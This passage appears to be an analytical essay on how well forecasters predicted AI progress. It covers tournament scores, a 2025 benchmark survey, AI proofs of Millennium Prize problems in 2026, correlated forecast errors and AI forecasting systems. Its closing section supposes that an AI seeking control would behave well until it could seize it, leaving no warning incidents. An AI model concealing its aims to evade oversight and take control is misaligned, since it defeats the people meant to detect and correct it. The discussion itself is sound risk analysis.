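The experts' surprise averages 2.2 bits per question, and the superforecasters' averages 3.7. The experts' olympiad forecast was close to the 8% Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky.

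The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

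The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The test could easily have missed a real relationship, because the participants' scores were close together and there were only 38 questions, many of them about energy or weapons. The result therefore doesn't show that the worried and unworried forecasters are equally right about 2100. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance, and superforecasters gave it 1%.

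### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025

A different group made more accurate forecasts over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest about how far AI would get by the end of the year. Most had some experience in the field, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with what happened. Some respondents gave 80% ranges, and the last column shows how often those ranges contained the correct answer.

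| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
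| Yearly revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with one large underestimate and one moderate overestimate. Some respondents whose Cybench forecasts were too low thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because those would suggest their models were dangerous.

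The revenue forecast was far too low, and its partly outdated starting figure explains only some of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of this for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI considers the 30% forecast an underestimate. Many respondents had doubted that AI would give meaningful help to people with only basic training. But it isn't very surprising when a single event with a 30% probability happens, and the outcome depended on OpenAI's judgment rather than on any harm.

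### Were the ranges too narrow?

An 80% range should contain the answer 80% of the time. Across all seven questions, 702 of the 906 ranges did, or 77%, which looks almost perfect. (About a third of the respondents gave ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.)

The ranges for revenue were worse than the average suggests, with 42% missing the answer, about twice as many as should have. They were clearly centred too low, but a forecaster who knows that their central estimate could be badly wrong should give a wider range. On RE-Bench, where the median was nearly right, 87% of the ranges contained the answer, so people can be overconfident on one question and slightly underconfident on another.

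Earlier forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict scores on AI benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both gave very little probability to progress as fast as what happened, and actual scores fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". The machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

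### A 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute announced a $1 million prize for solving each of seven mathematics problems, called the Millennium Prize problems. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of them that year.

It took only until 8 September. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. A computer checked the proof. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's AI. Independent mathematicians confirmed it, according to ERR's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid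 miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*.

If an event forecast at 5% happens, it carries 4.3 bits of surprise. The 5% is close to what someone would get from history alone, since before 2026 mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in about 26 years, or roughly 4% a year. But there were reasons to forecast higher. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says that everyone agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next to be solved, and people were already close to solving it.

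Forecasters had been less wrong about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem than about when. In November 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one (isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*). On a stricter Metaculus question, which required an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, the median forecast from 17 people was December 2035.

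The second proof shows how much these events depend on one another. If the six open problems were independent and AI had a 5% chance of solving at least one in a year, it would have about a 0.1% chance of solving two or more. The two proofs came within eleven weeks. A general jump in AI's mathematical ability is a much better explanation than two separate pieces of luck.

### A hundred misses with one cause

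Many AI forecasts depend on the overall pace of AI progress, so if progress is faster than expected, forecasters will underestimate AI performance in mathematics, programming and computer use at once. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's benchmarks are strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 AI milestones a 10% chance, and all 100 happen. If the milestones were independent, that result would carry 332 bits of surprise, and the forecasts would be indefensible. But suppose all 100 happen in a fast year and none in a slow one, and the forecaster gave a fast year a 10% chance. Then the first milestone carries 3.3 bits and the other 99 carry none, because they were certain to follow. The 100 failed forecasts should then count as one, even if a critic lists them separately.

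Most cases lie somewhere between these two. If n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always move together), they tell us as much about the forecaster's average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts would.

| Correlation between errors | What 100 forecasts are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 independent forecasts |
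| 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

If the questions have a correlation of 0.5, then however many there are, they provide no more information than two independent questions would. Learning more requires questions that depend on something else, or forecasts from other years.

The credit the tournament's experts deserve depends on how independent their four AI questions were. If the questions were independent, the results would raise the odds that the experts understand AI better than the superforecasters by a factor of about 65. If the four together provided only as much evidence as one typical question, the factor would be less than 3. The successes of 2025 are also weaker evidence than they appear, because five good benchmark forecasts may reflect little more than one good guess about the pace of progress.

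### Bad luck or a bad method?

Some experts who spoke to Alexander see nothing wrong with the forecasters' methods. Even when forecasters are well calibrated, some events they give a 5% chance will happen. Since AI capabilities are correlated, the misses from 2022 to 2026 may be one large failure, and later forecasts could be too high as easily as too low.

Others think superforecasters' usual method doesn't suit AI. Superforecasters typically start with how often something has happened before and adjust a little for present circumstances. That works well for elections and wars but badly for a technology that improves quickly and steadily, where a forecaster may do better by trusting a big idea such as scaling laws, the finding that AI improves predictably with more computing power and data.

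Correlation can easily explain many misses in one year, but it is a weaker explanation for misses year after year. Forecasters in 2026 knew about the earlier misses and could have raised their estimates. If they had adjusted fully, each round would be equally likely to be too high or too low, and the chance of five rounds in a row being too low would be 1 in 32. The actual record is less one-sided than that, because the 2025 benchmark forecasts were about right. People who compile lists of failed forecasts may also overlook the successes.

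A bad method still seems the better explanation for the superforecasters' results, because people who used other methods did better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that advances those leaders predicted for six months ahead usually took between six and 18 months. The leaders have an interest in sounding optimistic, and the same habit would have made their forecasts badly wrong in a slower period.

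Underestimating the pace of AI doesn't necessarily mean underestimating the risk of catastrophe by the same amount. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied gave 1%, up from their earlier 0.225% for extinction caused by AI. The experts gave 6%, up from 2%. Part of each increase may come from other dangers, because the new question wasn't limited to extinction caused by AI. Even assuming the technology arrived, the superforecasters' estimate was below the experts' original 2%. Most of the disagreement between the two groups must therefore be about what such AI would do, which none of the resolved questions tests.

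### How good are AI forecasters?

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. The best of them also ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which no AI had done before. The comparison depends on a statistical adjustment because the institute last collected human forecasts for the test in 2024.

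Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that many of the supposedly real-world questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really about data that an AI can look up. But AI has also done well in live contests. In July, Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win that summer's Metaculus Cup. By late August, with the contest still running, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first.

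Those standings come from Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies and attributes the agents' success mainly to effort. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take a person a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This research helps less in forecasting AI catastrophe, because there are few relevant records to read.

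Advice about AI risk also requires conditional forecasts, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments sign a treaty to slow AI down. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a better test.

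Even a perfect conditional forecast might not show whether the treaty would help. Governments would be more likely to sign one after a frightening incident, so worlds with a treaty could be more dangerous than worlds without one, even if the treaty itself reduces the danger. To find out whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation, the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game. Unlike in the real world, they can go back to a saved point, change one decision and replay from there many times to see what difference the decision made.

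There is even less evidence about long-range forecasts. Alexander knows of one encouraging study of forecasts over 25 years, but it tested people. Researchers can't easily test an AI on past decades, because its training data includes what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that claims of AI matching the best humans often came from tests on questions with known answers, and that live forecasting had not reliably reproduced those results.

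AI forecasters can share mistakes too. Two systems put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Their agreement is weaker evidence because they rely on similar models and training data. The same caution applies to the four models that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 6% in the institute's weekly forecasts.

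### What small harms can reveal

Small disasters can be early warnings of large ones. Suppose every large AI disaster starts as a small incident that people fail to contain. The yearly risk of a large disaster then depends on how many small incidents occur and how often one escalates. Within a few years, people can count the incidents and see whether forecasters predicted too many or too few.

The chance that an incident escalates is much harder to measure. If 30 incidents all stay small, the escalation rate is unlikely to be as high as 10%, because a 10% rate would produce such a run only 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). It would take about 300 small incidents in a row to make a 1% rate equally unlikely. But at ten incidents a year, a 1% rate still means nearly a 10% chance of catastrophe every year, so a long record without escalation can be consistent with a very high risk.

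The calculation also assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones. More capable AI could make each incident harder to contain, while a frightening incident could lead people to build better safeguards. Some disasters might also happen without smaller incidents beforehand. Criminals using AI will probably try many small attacks before a large one succeeds, but an AI seeking control has a reason to behave well until it can take it.

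We can therefore learn more from small harms about some families of catastrophe than about others. Misuse and combinations of lesser failures are the two families most likely to leave a long record of minor cases. They account for 8 of the spread forecaster's 20 percentage points, but only 2 of the concentrated forecaster's. Most of her forecast depends on loss of control, where years without a serious incident could mean either that AI is safe or that it is waiting for a chance to take control.
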